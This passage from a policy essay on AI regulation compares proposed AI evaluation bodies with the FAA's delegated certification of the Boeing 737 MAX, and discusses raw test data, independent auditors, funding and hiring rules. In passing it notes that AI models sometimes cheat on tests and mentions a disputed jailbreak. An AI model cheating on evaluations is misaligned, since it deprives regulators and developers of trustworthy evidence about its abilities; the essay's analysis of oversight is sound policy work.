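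Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, criticized the voluntary stage in TechCentral: "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." He also warns that a process limited to companies can help governments appear to be acting. Hassabis would presumably reply that the voluntary stage is temporary, but his plan sets no date for ending it. The proposed body would decide much of what counts as proof that its tests work, and would get most of its money from the companies it could then block.

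### The FAA and the 737 MAX

The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, so it has the power that OpenAI's June plan would deny to CAISI. But it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every design, and American law lets it delegate much of the work to manufacturers' employees. The FAA used to appoint these people individually, and they reported to its own engineers. From 2009, Boeing ran its own certification unit and chose its members. An FAA office of just over 40 people supervised the unit's staff of about 1,500 Boeing employees.

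The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and didn't submit the revised assessment to the FAA. The FAA had by then left approval of the assessment to a unit within Boeing, and some officials who needed to know about the change didn't learn of it until after the first crash.

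An international review team invited by the FAA reported in October 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge it properly. The team also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the FAA. In September 2020, a US House committee reported that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to this kind of MCAS fault, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the test and kept assuming that pilots would react within about four seconds. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers.

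The FAA's problems with the 737 MAX went beyond Boeing. After the first crash, the FAA did its own analysis and estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The agency had an independent risk estimate and the power to ground the MAX, but didn't do so until after the second crash.

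A separate committee appointed by the US Transportation Secretary defended delegation in January 2020, calling the certification system effective and arguing that the FAA couldn't do without it. Congress kept but changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual members of a manufacturer's unit, and manufacturers must disclose information about systems like MCAS. The law also penalises managers who interfere with employees doing the FAA's work.

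An AI agency on this model would start in a weaker position than the FAA did. Aviation had decades of accident investigations and agreed ways to test a wing or an engine, while AI testers still disagree about how to score an attempt in which the model cheats. The agency would therefore be more tempted to delegate. Anthropic's plan improves on the FAA's approach by using independent evaluators who wouldn't work for the developer. But the option that stops the agency from acting on its own risk assessment would legally require it to repeat the FAA's failure to act after the first crash.

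### Using expertise without deferring to it

The simulator test is a good reason to ask developers for raw data as well as their conclusions. Boeing concluded that pilots would react in time, and the FAA needed the test record to see why that was doubtful. The FDA often asks drug companies for data on individual patients and repeats the analysis itself. An AI regulator could ask for every attempt at a test, including abandoned ones, with the time limits and tools used. METR's account of OpenAI's agents would have been much weaker if METR had relied on the transcripts OpenAI first selected.

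A regulator can also ask several developers the same question. Competitors know enough to spot each other's exaggerations and have a reason to point them out, as Anthropic did when it disputed Amazon's jailbreak. They are less useful where their interests coincide. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all welcomed Hassabis's plan within a day, but their support is little evidence of whether an industry-funded body would be tough on them. For questions like that, the regulator needs academics, security companies and victims of AI-assisted attacks.

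Publishing developers' advice lets other people respond to it. Three developers privately edited a draft of the American review procedure in 2026, and outsiders still can't compare their edits with the final version. But publication isn't enough by itself. Yackee and Yackee, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), studied 40 American regulations and found that agencies tended to change their drafts in the direction business commenters wanted. A regulator could therefore pay for some independent responses and explain in writing why it accepted or rejected each developer's main suggestions. It could still keep dangerous test details secret.

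The patent study supports rules on future jobs. Anthropic suggests a waiting period before evaluators can work for a developer, and government testers could have one too. A year would be enough to make a job offer less tempting during a review. Five years would probably put off many of the people the government most needs. A tester who joins from a developer should sell any shares in it and stay out of decisions about its models for a while. They could still teach colleagues how to get the best performance from a model.

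The best evidence on paying for independent checks comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the funding.

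Anthropic proposes something similar, with pooled funding and, in high-stakes cases, random assignment of highly rated evaluators. The money could still come from developers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but Congress decides how much the agency may spend. A law that charged six frontier developers $20 million a year each would raise $120 million, twelve times CAISI's current funding. Each developer would have to pay the same amount the following year, even if it disliked the regulator's findings.
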